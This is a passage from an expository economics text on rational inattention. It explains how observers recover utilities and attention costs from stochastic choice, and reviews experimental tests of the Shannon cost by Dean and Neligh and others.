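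The inequality is needed because a strategy can satisfy the formula without being optimal. For example, always taking plan A satisfies it, since a base rate of 100% gives a choice probability of 100% in every state. To tell whether this is the first employee's best strategy, the observer has to check the inequality for plan B. If A is better in 70% of years, the left-hand side for B is $0.7e^{-1.1} + 0.3e^{1.1}$, or about 1.13, so she should sometimes take B. If A is better in 80% of years, it is about 0.87, so she should never take B.

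In the second case, the observer learns only an inequality about B's utility. Suppose the observer knows that $\lambda$ is 100 dollars and that B is worth 110 dollars less than A in the years when A is better. Since the employee never takes B, B can be worth at most about 130 dollars more than A in the other years. Her choices would be the same if B were worth 110 dollars more than A in those years, if it were worth 10 dollars more, or if it were worth less than A.

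Caplin and colleagues give an example with ten goods, one worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. The chance of being the valuable one falls from 22% for the first good to 3% for the tenth. If $\lambda$ is 1, the chooser only takes one of the first three, and whichever she takes has a 31% chance of being the valuable one. She ignores the fourth good because its 11.5% chance of being valuable is just below the cut-off of 11.6%.

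Suppose the observer knows the prior and the value of every good except one that the chooser never takes. If the unknown value is the fourth good's, the inequality shows that this good is worth at most 1.01 when it is the valuable one, which is close to the true value. For the tenth good, the limit is 2.03, about twice the true value. The chooser's ignoring a good reveals less about its value when the good is less likely to be valuable.

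A chooser may even never choose an option that is better on average than everything she picks. In another of Caplin and colleagues' examples, a safe option is always worth 5.5, and each of five risky options is equally likely to be worth 10 or nothing. If $\lambda$ is 30, she always takes the safe option. If $\lambda$ is 2, she never takes it, because at least one of the five risky options is nearly always worth 10. If $\lambda$ is 1, she takes it occasionally, mostly after learning that all the risky options are worthless. An observer who saw only the case where $\lambda$ is 2 might think that she disliked the safe option.

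If a decision maker never picks an option, removing the ones she does pick may lead her to choose it, and the observer could then use the formula. Removing the option she never picks doesn't help the observer, because she would gather the same information and make the same choices without it.

### What a known cost predicts across menus

Lipnowski and Ravid (2023), in *Predicting Choice from Information Costs*, show that when the utilities are unknown, an observer who knows the cost function can predict almost nothing about choices from a single menu. They prove that any choice pattern with a finite attention cost is either optimal for some utilities or arbitrarily close to a pattern that is. A finite amount of data from one menu therefore cannot contradict an assumed cost, unless the chooser does something that the cost makes impossible.

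If all the choice probabilities in a menu are above zero, an observer who assumes the Shannon cost can always find utilities that fit them perfectly, even if the chooser has a different cost or is picking at random. To do so, the observer sets the utility of each option in each state to $\lambda\ln\big(P_i(\omega)/P_i\big)$. The denominator of the formula is then 1, so the formula returns the same probabilities, and the optimality condition holds with equality for every option.

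The same step works for other smooth costs. Lipnowski and Ravid show that if the chooser picks every option with positive probability in every state, the utility of each option in a given state equals the marginal cost of picking it more often in that state, plus a term that is the same for all options. For a posterior-separable cost, the observer draws the tangent to $\psi$ at each revealed posterior and extends it to the point where state $\omega$ is certain. The difference in utility between two options in state $\omega$ is the difference between the heights of their tangents at that point. With the Shannon cost, this gives the inverted formula above.

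Once the observer has these utilities, they can use the cost to predict much about choices from other menus. Lipnowski and Ravid prove that, under conditions the Shannon cost meets, most patterns of choice from a full menu determine the pattern for every smaller menu. The table shows their example, with three equally likely states and three options. Each cell lists the choice probabilities in the order given in the column heading.

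| State | x, y and z | x and y | y and z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5, 2/5, 2/5 | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/5, 1/5, 2/5 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| 3 | 2/5, 2/5, 1/5 | 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/3 |

In the full menu, all three base rates are 1/3. In state 1 the chooser picks y twice as often as x, so under the Shannon cost y must be worth $\lambda\ln 2$ more than x in that state. By the same reasoning, y is worth $\lambda\ln 2$ less than x in state 2, and the two options are worth the same in state 3. An observer who had seen only the full menu could put these utilities into the formula and predict every number in the other two columns.

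An observer with data from several menus can test the prediction. Each menu gives an estimate of the utility difference between any two options in it, and if the same utilities generated all the data, these estimates must agree. The estimates can be compared even when no two menus share a pair of options. For example, if three menus contain x and y, y and z, and x and z, the advantage of x over y plus the advantage of y over z must equal the advantage of x over z. In general, the utility differences around any cycle of options and menus must sum to zero in every state. Lipnowski and Ravid compare this to Kirchhoff's law that the voltages around a closed loop in a circuit sum to zero.

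They prove that a data set passes this test for every cycle exactly when a single utility function and the assumed cost explain all of it, as long as the chooser picks each available option at least some of the time in every state. The observer need not check every cycle, because longer cycles combine shorter ones. In the example, two cycles and three states give six equations, all of which hold under the Shannon cost.

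By contrast, NIAS and NIAC take the utilities as known and leave the cost unspecified. The cycle test doesn't require probability points, other information about payoffs, or even $\lambda$, which multiplies every term and cancels. The test is weaker if the chooser never picks some options, because its equations omit the inequalities for those options. A data set can then satisfy every equation even though no single utility function explains it.

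### If the assumed cost is wrong

Some wrong assumptions about the cost have little effect on the recovered utilities. Suppose the true cost is the square of mutual information, but an observer assumes the Shannon cost. The observer will still recover the right relative utilities from one menu because, as Matějka and McKay explain, the cost function affects choices in a single problem only through the marginal cost of information at the chooser's best strategy. That marginal cost takes the place of $\lambda$ in the formula.

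The difference shows when the observer compares menus. In Lipnowski and Ravid's example, the chooser acquires 0.044 nats of information from the menu of three options and 0.038 from each menu of two. If her cost were the square of mutual information, her marginal cost would be 16% higher in the larger menu. The advantage of y over x in state 1 would have to be 16% larger in that menu than in the menu of x and y, although the options are the same. So the data fit the Shannon cost perfectly but are inconsistent with its square, and Lipnowski and Ravid show the same is true of every power above one.

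Other errors distort the recovered utilities even within one menu. Fosgerau and colleagues simulate a chooser facing five options whose payoffs are drawn independently from the same distribution. Under her attention cost, the options form a group of three and a group of two, and looking at one option also tells her something about the others in its group. She picks each option in the larger group 22% of the time and each in the smaller group 17%. Under the Shannon cost, options that look alike beforehand are chosen equally often overall, so an observer who assumed that cost would wrongly conclude that the options in the larger group tend to pay more.

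The standard formula also assumes that the chooser knows each option's payoff in each state. *Inattention to States and Characteristics* (2025) examines choices where learning these payoffs takes effort, as when an employee knows neither her future health nor what a plan covers. Such a chooser leans towards options with common characteristics, and an analyst using the standard formula could mistake this for a taste for those characteristics.

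An example shows how much the assumed cost matters. Someone notices a new mole and either sees a doctor or stays at home. When people like her stay at home, the mole is harmless 99% of the time, and when they see a doctor, it is serious 60% of the time. Under the Shannon cost, staying at home is better by $\lambda\ln(0.99/0.40)$, or $0.91\lambda$, if the mole is harmless. Seeing a doctor is better by $\lambda\ln(0.60/0.01)$, or $4.09\lambda$, if it is serious. Missing a serious mole is therefore about 4.5 times as bad for her as an unnecessary visit, so without more information she should see a doctor whenever the chance that the mole is serious exceeds 18%.

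Now suppose her cost is still posterior-separable, but $\psi$ is the sum of the squared probabilities. The same choices then imply that missing a serious mole is only 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, and that she should go when the chance of a serious mole exceeds 31%. The estimates differ because the Shannon cost rises very steeply near certainty, so only a strong fear of missing something serious could explain why she is 99% sure when she stays at home. With the squared probabilities, the cost rises much less steeply there. If the chance were 25%, an adviser who assumed the Shannon cost would send her to the doctor, while one who assumed the other cost would tell her to stay at home.

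An observer who assumes no particular cost can use only NIAS, since NIAC always holds in a single problem. NIAS implies that the chance at which she should start going lies between 1% and 60%, and every value in that range fits some attention cost. Narrowing this range to a single number depends mostly on the form assumed for the cost, and Dewan and Neligh's dot-counting experiment suggests that the form differs between people.

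## Checking the assumed cost against behaviour

Experimenters who set the payoffs can check an assumed attention cost, because they know which utilities it should recover. The Shannon cost is easy to check because $\lambda$ is its only free parameter. A person's accuracy in one problem therefore determines the behaviour it predicts for her in many others.

### What the Shannon cost predicts

Suppose two states are equally likely, and a right answer earns $s$ while a wrong one earns nothing. Under the Shannon cost, a person's accuracy $p$ satisfies

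$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{\lambda}.$$

The log odds of a right answer therefore rise in proportion to the stakes. If she is right 60% of the time at a stake of 5, her log odds are 0.405. At a stake of 95 they should be 19 times as large, or 7.70, so she should be right 99.95% of the time.

Small changes in the prior should leave her posteriors unchanged. The first employee behaved this way when plan A became the better plan in 70% of years instead of 50%. She took A more often, but whichever plan she took was still the better one 75% of the time. To see why, write $v(\gamma)$ for the expected utility of the best option at posterior $\gamma$. For any posterior-separable cost, her gross payoff minus her attention cost is

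$$\sum_\gamma \pi(\gamma)\,\big[v(\gamma) - \psi(\gamma)\big] + \psi(\mu).$$

The last term depends only on her prior, so she cannot change it. Each posterior therefore has a net value, $v(\gamma) - \psi(\gamma)$, that stays the same when the prior changes. For the employee, this value is highest when she is 75% sure of one plan or the other. Her posteriors must average to her prior, and for any prior between 25% and 75% she can reach the same two posteriors in different proportions. If A is better in 80% of years, no mixture of the two averages to her prior, and her best strategy is to learn nothing.

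The Shannon cost also implies that people treat states with equal payoffs alike, because the logit formula depends on a state only through the options' payoffs in it. Someone who has to say whether most of 100 balls are red should be right as often when 60 are red as when 51 are. Splitting one state into two with the same payoffs should make no difference either. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, call this property *invariance under compression* and prove that the Shannon cost is the only posterior-separable cost that has it. They regard it as an ideal form of attention, in which only payoff-relevant facts affect behaviour.

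Other posterior-separable costs also imply the prediction about priors, but do not necessarily imply the ones about stakes and equal payoffs. If $\psi$ itself can change with the prior, as in a wider class that Caplin and colleagues also study, the prediction about priors no longer follows either. Denti's condition, no improving posterior cycles, tests for separability when the payoffs change instead of the prior.

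### Adding an option to change what people learn

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) tested these predictions on students in New York. The journal version, Dean and Neligh (2023), reaches the same conclusions. Each screen showed 100 red and blue balls, and participants knew beforehand how likely each number of red balls was. They had no time limit, so they could have got nearly every answer right by counting. They also had little reason to hurry, because they had to stay until everyone in the session had finished.

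Dean and Neligh first checked whether attention responds to the decision at all. It does not in random utility models or in *signal detection theory*, a standard model in psychology in which a person receives a signal of fixed quality and makes the best use of it. Both therefore satisfy regularity, so adding an option should never make an existing one more popular. Dean and Neligh looked for violations with 28 participants, using a problem that Matějka and McKay had described.

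The screen showed either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal probability. In one version of the problem, participants chose between a safe option, which gave a 50% chance of winning 20 dollars, and a risky option, which gave a slightly higher chance with 51 red balls and a lower one with 49. They had little to gain by counting. In the other version, they could also choose a third option, which gave a 100% chance with 49 red balls and no chance with 51. This made it worthwhile to learn the number of red balls, and anyone who became sure that there were 51 did best by taking the risky option.

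The payoffs of the risky option varied between four groups of seven people. The last two columns show how often people chose that option when there were 51 red balls.

| Risky option's payoff with 49 and 51 red balls | Certainty of 51 needed to prefer it to the safe option | Chosen without the third option | Chosen with the third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 55 | 67% | 51% | 60% |
| 40 and 52 | 83% | 21% | 63% |
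| 30 and 55 | 80% | 21% | 47% |
| 30 and 52 | 91% | 20% | 52% |

Across all four groups, the share rose from 28% to 56%, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 49 red balls it barely moved, from 5% to 7%, so participants had got better at telling when to take the risky option, rather than simply coming to like it more. The change was smallest in the first group, where people needed less certainty and already took the risky option half the time.

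Of the 28 participants, 39% individually showed a significant increase. Anyone who fitted a random utility model to these choices would have to conclude that people's tastes changed with the options on offer.

### Accuracy rises too slowly with the stakes

Dean and Neligh tested the prediction about stakes with the ball-counting experiment, in which 52 people were right 67% of the time for a 5% chance of a prize and 75% of the time for a 95% chance. Under the Shannon cost, 67% accuracy at the lower stake implies almost perfect accuracy at the higher one. The Shannon cost also assumes that the unit cost $\lambda$ is constant, but the accuracies at the four stakes correspond to values of about 7, 44, 74 and 85 probability points per nat. Caplin and Dean had already found in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy* (2013) that people respond less to incentives than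 the Shannon cost implies.

The journal version adds a task in which 55 participants judged whether three or four of seven equations were correct. Caplin and colleagues reanalysed the data and report that raising the stake from 5 to 95 points increased accuracy only from 83% to 84%.

Pooling participants could produce a weak response to stakes even if everyone had a Shannon cost. People with low costs are nearly perfect at every stake and people with very high costs are always close to guessing, so the average over both groups changes little as the stake rises. Dean and Neligh therefore also tested each person separately, using accuracy at one stake to predict accuracy at a higher one. Across 221 such comparisons, accuracy was significantly lower than predicted in 66 and significantly higher in eight, so pooling is not the whole explanation. Still, 21 participants showed no significant departure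 from the Shannon cost, though with only 50 answers at each stake, the test could easily miss a moderate departure.

The more general theory did better. The choices of 81% of participants showed no significant violation of NIAS or NIAC, so some attention cost could explain them. But these costs differed widely between people. Some people were close to guessing at every stake, some were nearly always right even for a 5% chance of the prize, and others became much more accurate when the stakes rose. Participants were also more accurate in whichever problem they faced first. When Dean and Neligh left out each person's first problem, 88% showed no significant violation, and accuracy still rose less with the stakes than the Shannon cost predicts.

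An observer who assumes the Shannon cost will recover utilities that are too close together. If the observer works out $\lambda$ from the 5-point problem and uses it to estimate the stakes in the 95-point problem, the estimate is about 8 points. If the observer starts from the 95-point problem instead, the estimate for the 5-point problem is about 59. Either way, stakes that differ by a factor of 19 seem to differ by a factor of 1.6. The observer would similarly conclude that someone who chooses a surgeon only a little more carefully than a restaurant cares only a little more about the surgery.

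### A fixed limit instead of a cost

People might also respond weakly because they cannot learn more, however hard they try. Under a fixed learning capacity, a person can use any strategy within her limit for free, but nothing beyond it. She should then never do better in a problem by using the strategy she used in another:

$$G_m(\bar\pi_m) \;\geq\; G_m(\bar\pi_n) \quad \text{for every pair of problems } m, n.$$

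Caplin and colleagues call this condition *no improving switches* (NIS), and prove that choices fit some fixed capacity if and only if they satisfy it. The comparison must allow the person to pick the best option after each signal, so that comparing a problem with itself amounts to NIAS. If only the reward for a right answer changes, NIS requires accuracy to be the same at every stake. Participants in the ball-counting experiment failed NIS, which is stricter than NIAC.

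In the equations task, accuracy rose with the stakes, but by too little to rule out chance. Accuracy was already above 80% at the lower stake, which left little room for more effort to improve it.

Dewan and Neligh's experiment gives the clearest contrast. Its participants counted dots in one task and judged the size of an angle in another. Both tasks had five possible answers, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Grouping the rewards into quarters gives the following accuracies.

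| Size of the reward | Counting dots | Judging angles |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 48% | 45% |
| Second quarter | 54% | 44% |
| Third quarter | 64% | 46% |
| Highest quarter | 71% | 44% |

A person who is unsure how many dots there are can count them again, but looking longer at an angle apparently does not help much. Caplin and colleagues point out that this pattern does not prove a hard limit. Participants may have been able to judge angles better, but only with more effort than even the largest reward justified.

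If accuracy doesn't respond to the stakes, an observer can't use it to infer how much people care about them, whichever of the two explanations is right. Someone who applied the Shannon formula to the angles task with a constant $\lambda$ would conclude that participants valued a large chance of winning no more than a small one. The observer needs some evidence that effort improves performance in a task before treating accuracy as a sign of how much a person cares.

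### Changing what people expect

To test the prediction about priors, Dean and Neligh had 54 participants decide whether a screen showed 47 or 53 red balls. A right answer always earned ten dollars, but the probability of 47 red balls was 50%, 60%, 75% or 85%, and participants knew which.

The data partly supported the prediction. Dean and Neligh used each person's accuracy at the 50% prior to work out whether that person should still pay attention at the other priors. For instance, someone who was right 70% of the time should stop looking when the prior reaches 75% and always give the likelier answer. Among participants who should clearly have stopped looking, 33% to 46% always gave the likelier answer, depending on the prior, compared with only 3% to 14% of those who should clearly have kept looking.

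More than half of those who should have stopped looking therefore still gave the unlikely answer at least once. Those who should have gone on looking behaved much as predicted. Their posteriors stayed roughly constant when the prior changed, and only one of six comparisons showed a difference significant even at the 10% level. Dean and Neligh note that if some screens were easier than others, people would look worse on this test than they are, because a person who should usually ignore the screen may notice that a particular one is easy.

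Participants took the prior into account. Ignoring it would have led them to give the unlikely answer too often and violate NIAS. On average, they clearly satisfied NIAS at the first three priors but only just satisfied it at 85%, where 11% of participants significantly violated it. When participants gave the unlikely answer at that prior, they were right about half the time. Under the Shannon cost, anyone who gave that answer should have been right more than 85% of the time, since otherwise looking at the screen would not have been worth the effort. Participants gave the unlikely answer only 15% of the time, so a few careless clicks may explain part of the gap.

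The effect on recovered utilities is large. A correct answer earned ten dollars in either state, and at the 50% prior the inverted logit formula correctly gives it about the same value in both ($1.1\lambda$ and $1.0\lambda$). At the 85% prior, the same formula gives it a value of $0.6\lambda$ in the likely state and $1.7\lambda$ in the unlikely one. An observer using these values would think that participants cared especially about catching the rare case.

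In the earlier mole example, the Shannon cost implied that people feared missing a serious mole 4.5 times as much as making an unnecessary visit. If people click carelessly, or keep checking for rare events when, under the theory, they should stop, part of that apparent fear does not reflect what they want.

### States that look alike

The prediction that people treat states with equal payoffs alike failed most clearly. Dean and Neligh asked 23 people whether the number of red balls was in the lower or upper half of a range centred on 50. The range contained between 8 and 20 equally likely numbers, and a right answer always earned ten dollars. Each extra ball of distance from the middle raised accuracy by about three percentage points, whereas the Shannon cost predicts that distance has no effect.

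The failure depends on the task. An earlier draft, Dean and Neligh (2017), also describes a version with letters in place of balls, where the prediction was a reasonable approximation. A screen with 49 red balls looks more like one with 51 than like one with 60, but letters have no such obvious scale of similarity.

An observer who ignores how similar states look will think people don't care about a difference when they only find it hard to see. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time when a state is hard to recognise and 85% of the time when it is easy, and both answers are equally common overall. An observer using the Shannon formula would infer that a right answer is worth twice as much in the easy state, though it may be worth exactly the same. In an insurance choice, people might respond strongly to a monthly premium printed in large type and weakly to an exclusion that closely resembles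 a harmless clause. The observer would then infer that they care about the premium but not the exclusion.

### Cost functions that fit better

Dean and Neligh fitted several alternatives to their data. One way to weaken the response to the stakes is to raise mutual information to a power, so that each further unit costs more than the last. Another is to replace Shannon's entropy with *generalised entropy*, which has an extra parameter $\rho$. For two states, the condition for the best accuracy becomes

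$$s = \frac{\kappa}{\rho - 1}\Big[\big(2(1-p)\big)^{1-\rho} - (2p)^{1-\rho}\Big],$$

where $\kappa$ sets the overall level of the cost. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the right-hand side approaches $\kappa$ times the log odds, which is the Shannon case. When $\rho$ is large, the cost climbs much faster as a person nears certainty.

For the ball-counting data, the best-fitting $\rho$ is about 13. With that value, predicted accuracy rises from 69% at the lowest stake to 76% at the highest, close to the observed 67% and 75%. With the best-fitting Shannon cost, predicted accuracy rises from 54% to 96%.

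Neither change makes similar states harder to tell apart. For that, Dean and Neligh used a cost proposed by Hébert and Woodford, which groups states into overlapping *neighbourhoods*. If neighbourhood $X_i$ has prior probability $\mu(X_i)$ and unit cost $\kappa_i$, the total is

$$K = \sum_i \mu(X_i)\,\kappa_i\, I_i,$$

where $I_i$ is the mutual information between state and signal for someone who already knows that the state is in $X_i$. Dean and Neligh used one neighbourhood containing every state and a small one for each pair of adjacent numbers. Learning whether there are 50 or 51 red balls reduces uncertainty within a small neighbourhood as well as the large one, so the person pays for it twice. A signal that only separates 41 from 60 adds nothing to the cost of any small neighbourhood.

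The table compares four costs on the stakes and similarity experiments together. The score is the Bayesian information criterion, which measures how closely each model fits the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. Lower scores are better.

| Cost | Allows a weak response to stakes | Keeps posteriors fixed when the prior changes slightly | Makes similar states harder | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
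| Shannon | No | Yes | No | 1,689 |
| Neighbourhoods with Shannon entropy | No | Yes | Yes | 1,690 |
| Neighbourhoods with mutual information raised to a power | Yes | No | Yes | 670 |
| Neighbourhoods with generalised entropy | Yes | Yes | Yes | 647 |

No single cost described everyone. In the stakes experiment, one of the two costs that allow a weak response was best for 42% of participants, the Shannon cost was best for 29%, and a model in which participants were inattentive and gave only one answer was best for the other 29%. In the similarity experiment, a cost with neighbourhoods was best for 73%. In the experiment on priors, the power cost, the only one that does not keep posteriors fixed, was best for 43%, more than any other. This further suggests that posterior-separable costs do not fully describe how people respond to a changing prior.

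There is a theoretical reason to use neighbourhoods, in addition to their fit. Hébert and Woodford derive posterior-separable costs from a model in which a person gathers evidence a little at a time, so they don't need to assume that people choose a whole attention strategy at once. The model's main input is a table of numbers describing how hard each state is to learn about and how hard it is to tell states apart. Researchers can therefore build in what psychologists know about perception.

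Letting every pair of states have its own difficulty makes utilities harder to recover. If people often miss a state, it may be hard to recognise, or they may care little about it. Only the second explanation is possible under the Shannon cost, but the more flexible cost allows both, and the observer can't tell from the choices which is right.

Dean and Neligh could avoid this problem because they set the payoffs and knew that the number of balls determined which screens looked alike. Caplin and colleagues prove that when the payoffs are known, rich enough data can even reveal the whole cost function. An observer who does not know the payoffs has to assume in advance which states are hard to tell apart, or measure this separately in a task where people's aims are known.

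### Do people know what attention is worth to them?

A better cost function does not help if people choose their attention poorly. Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, studied whether people correctly value tools that make attention easier, such as reminders. They looked at how much more people would pay for a tool when the reward for completing a task went up, rather than just whether people bought it, because someone who finds reminder emails annoying may sensibly refuse them.

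Let $q_1(r)$ be a person's chance of earning a reward $r$ with the tool, $q_0(r)$ her chance without it, and $W(r)$ the most she would pay for it. If she chooses her attention optimally and knows its cost, then

$$W'(r) = q_1(r) - q_0(r).$$

Suppose reminders raise a person's chance of finishing a task from 50% to 79%. An extra dollar of reward is worth 79 cents to her with reminders and 50 cents without, so she should be willing to pay 29 cents more for them when the reward is a dollar higher. She may also adjust her attention when the reward changes, but if the change is small, this adds almost nothing, as in the method that measured attention cost from the accuracy curve. The annoyance of the reminder emails doesn't affect the result because it is the same at both rewards.

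In the main test, 2,306 online workers could earn a bonus by completing a survey that opened between two days and six weeks later. They said how much they would pay for three reminder emails at each combination of bonus and delay, and most were then randomly assigned to receive the emails or not. Reminders raised the completion rate by 29 percentage points when the bonus was three or four dollars, and by 16 points when it was eleven or twelve. The reminders probably helped less at the higher bonuses because people tried harder to remember on their own.

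An extra dollar of bonus should therefore have raised what people would pay for reminders by about 29 cents at the low bonuses and 16 cents at the high ones. The actual increases were 7 cents and 2 cents. Participants also offered less for reminders when the delay was longer, even though reminders then helped more. They undervalued reminders in seven of the eight combinations of delay and bonus level, which suggests a systematic mistake. If they had only been unsure how well reminders work, they should have undervalued them where they helped a lot and overvalued them where they helped little.

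The same thing happened in a task much closer to Dean and Neligh's. Bronchetti and colleagues asked 1,465 people whether most of 100 equations on a screen were right or wrong. The majority made up 60% of the equations, and people answered correctly about 71% of the time. Cutting the number of equations to ten raised accuracy by 19 points, and increasing the majority to 95% raised it by 26.

For each extra dollar of reward, participants should have offered about 19 or 26 cents more for the easier version. They offered 10 cents more for the shorter task and nothing more for the clearer one. After seven rounds of practice, they offered 3 cents more for each. Telling people how well they had done did not improve their offers, and it worsened the offers of those who, by luck, had done no better on the short version than on the long one.

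A third experiment, with 1,373 students and alumni of a coding course, was less conclusive. The course offered a tool for planning when to study. Rewards for finishing lessons increased use of the tool by about three quarters as much as the theory implies, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out that the students valued the tool correctly.

The method that recovers wants and attention costs from choices between menus assumes that people foresee how hard it will be to learn, so these results are a serious problem for it. An observer who knew how much the reminders helped, and who took the prices people offered as optimal, would conclude that people valued an extra dollar at only 24 cents when bonuses were low and 12 cents when they were high. An observer who instead assumed that people valued an extra dollar at its full worth would conclude that the reminders hardly worked.

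State-dependent choices are less vulnerable to misjudgement, because a person who misjudges a tool she has rarely used may still give a sensible amount of attention to the task in front of her. Most of Dean and Neligh's participants passed a test of whether they did, but this may be partly because the test was easy. It required only that they not become less accurate when the stakes rose.

### How chess players spend their time

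Timed chess offers a stricter test outside the laboratory because the cost of attention is observable. Each extra second a player spends on one move leaves less time for the rest of the game. Howard (2024), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, used millions of online moves to compare the benefit of thinking slightly longer about the current move with the cost of having less time later. The two should be equal for a player who divides her time optimally.

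Howard found that, for highly skilled players, the time spent on a move was worth as much as the improvement it brought. Weaker players spent too long on their moves, so the time they used was worth more than the improvement. Players also departed further from the optimum when they had less time. A simple intervention improved how players divided their time, which suggests that at least some of them were making a mistake and did not just enjoy thinking about the position.

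The theory therefore fits best among people with long practice at the same kind of decision, as Maćkowiak and colleagues expected. For everyone else, an observer who assumes optimal attention will mistake effort for strength of preference. A weaker player who thinks for a minute about a move when twenty seconds would be optimal would seem to care unusually strongly about that move, or unusually little about the rest of the game.

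Even experienced chess players may not compare all their options. Salant and Spenkuch (2025) studied hundreds of millions of their moves, using a model in which complex moves are harder to evaluate correctly. The way complexity affected the players' choices fitted *satisficing*, which means settling for an option that seems good enough, but not a model in which players pick whichever move seems best. This need not contradict rational inattention, because satisficing can be the best strategy under some attention costs, as Dean and Neligh note. But if a player stops at the first move that seems good enough, her choice shows that the move met her standard, not how she would have ranked the moves she never considered.

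## Recovering utilities and costs together when both are unknown

*Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) notes that tests of costly attention usually require the observer to know the payoffs. Outside the laboratory, the observer often knows neither the payoffs nor the cost of attention. For example, an employer may be able to work out which insurance plan was better for an employee each year, but not how much the difference mattered to her or how hard she found the documents to read.

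### Changes that leave every choice the same

Suppose that the utilities $v_i(\omega)$ and the attention cost $K$ explain all of a person's choices. Then so do

$$v_i'(\omega) = c\,v_i(\omega) + t(\omega), \qquad K'(\pi) = c\,K(\pi),$$

where $c$ is any positive number and $t(\omega)$ is any amount that depends only on the state. The two employees from the first section differ only in $c$, which is ten times larger for one than for the other. The amounts $t(\omega)$ make no difference because she gets them whichever option she picks, so they raise the gross payoff of every attention strategy equally. An employer who wanted to know whether extra help would do the employee more good in a year of bad health would therefore need other evidence.

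The observer can also assign a higher cost to any strategy the decision maker never uses without changing the predicted choices, since she already rejects that strategy at the lower cost.

A single decision problem narrows down her utilities and costs much less, because NIAC always holds there and only NIAS restricts her utilities. The observer can always suppose that the attention strategy her choices reveal and any less informative strategy had zero cost, and that every other strategy was impossible.

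### What 75% accuracy reveals about the stakes

With two plans and two states, there are four utilities to recover. Choices depend only on the difference in utility between the plans in each state, so the four utilities reduce to two stakes. The stake $s_A$ is how much more the right plan is worth than the wrong one when plan A is better, and $s_B$ is the same difference when plan B is better. Multiplying both stakes by the same number changes nothing, so we can recover only their ratio from her choices.

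Suppose the two states are equally likely and the employee is right 75% of the time in each. When she picks plan A, switching to B would lose her $s_A$ three times out of four and gain her $s_B$ once. NIAS therefore requires $0.75\,s_A \geq 0.25\,s_B$. The same argument for plan B gives $0.75\,s_B \geq 0.25\,s_A$, so

$$\frac{1}{3} \;\leq\; \frac{s_B}{s_A} \;\leq\; 3.$$

An observer who assumed the Shannon cost would conclude that the ratio is exactly 1. Without that assumption, the right choice could matter up to three times as much in one state as in the other, in either direction. If the decision maker's accuracy is $p$ in both states, the ratio lies between $(1-p)/p$ and $p/(1-p)$, so the range widens as she becomes more accurate.

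| Accuracy in both states | Lowest ratio of the stakes | Highest ratio of the stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 0.33 | 3 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 9 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 99 |

The range widens because only her mistakes limit it. She could have avoided every mistake in state B by always taking plan B. If she still sometimes takes plan A in state B, being right in state A must matter enough to her to justify the risk. Someone who never makes a mistake reveals only that she prefers the right plan in each state.

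The ratio also limits what her attention can have cost. Without reading anything, she could always take the plan with the larger stake, so reading gains her

$$0.375\,(s_A + s_B) - 0.5\,\max(s_A, s_B).$$

If $s_A$ is 110 dollars, this gain is 27.5 dollars when $s_B$ is also 110, about 14 dollars when $s_B$ is 220, and nothing when $s_B$ is 330. At either end of the range, reading must therefore have taken her no effort. If the employer knew that reading took at least 20 dollars' worth of effort, $s_B$ would have to be between 90 and 170 dollars.

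### Choices that no utility and cost can explain

Caplin and Dean extended their test to unknown utilities. The observer knows which prize each option gives in each state, but not what the prizes are worth to the person. The person's choices pass if they satisfy both NIAS and NIAC for some assignment of utilities to the prizes.

Caplin and Dean also require at least one chosen option to be strictly better than some alternative at the chosen option's revealed posterior. Otherwise, giving every prize the same utility could explain any choices, because both conditions would then hold as equalities.

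They give an example with three options and two prizes that still fails. Suppose one of two boxes, left or right, contains a mug and the other a pen, and a third box always contains a mug. When a person can choose from all three, she always takes whichever of the first two holds the mug. When she can choose only from the first two, she always takes the left one.

She can't prefer the pen, because in the first problem she knew where it was and left it there. If she prefers the mug, she could have had one without effort by taking the third box. She found out where the other mug was anyway, so finding out must have been free. But then she should also have found out in the problem with only two boxes.

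Her total payoffs show the same contradiction. Let the mug be worth 1 and the pen 0, and let $q$ be the probability that the mug is in the right-hand box. Her gross payoffs in the two problems add up to $1 + (1 - q)$. If she had swapped her attention strategies, the total would have been 2, because the third box would have given her a mug in the first problem and full information would have given her one in the second. NIAC therefore fails for every prior that gives both states positive probability.

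### Why an unknown prior makes the test harder

If the observer knows the prior, the revealed posteriors are numbers, so NIAS gives inequalities between weighted sums of the unknown utilities. NIAC is slightly more complicated because the payoff from a swapped strategy depends on which option would be best after each signal. But swapping must not raise the total whichever options she would pick, so the observer can write a separate inequality for each combination of picks. All these inequalities are linear in the utilities, so standard software can solve them.

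If the prior is also unknown, the inequalities multiply unknown probabilities by unknown utilities, so they are no longer linear. The average of two solutions may not be a solution, which makes finding one much harder. Caplin and Dean note that the test can still fail, as the boxes show.

There is also a more basic problem if the stakes can differ freely between states. Suppose again that the employee is right 75% of the time in each state, and let $\mu$ be the probability she gives to state A before she reads anything. NIAS now requires only that

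$$\frac{1}{3} \;\leq\; \frac{(1-\mu)\,s_B}{\mu\,s_A} \;\leq\; 3.$$

Any ratio of the stakes satisfies this for some prior. Being right in state B could matter ten times as much to her as being right in state A, provided she thinks state B is a tenth as likely. If we know that a right answer earns the same prize in both states, then the stakes are equal and the prior must lie between 25% and 75%.

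Another solution is to measure her beliefs separately. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) considers people who care about the state itself, such as a pharmaceutical executive who stands to gain if a drug cures many patients. The observer asks about a *proxy*, something related to the state that the person has no stake in once the state is fixed. Knowing her beliefs, the observer can then recover her utility in each state from ordinary choices. For an inattentive person, the observer would have to measure the beliefs she held before she started learning.

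### How an uneven prior can reveal more

*A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception* (Caplin and Martin, 2011) studies unknown utilities without assuming that people choose their attention optimally. It assumes only that people have learned from experience what their choices tend to lead to. The observer then solves a linear problem to find utilities that satisfy NIAS. The journal version (2015) also uses NIAS to recover utilities.

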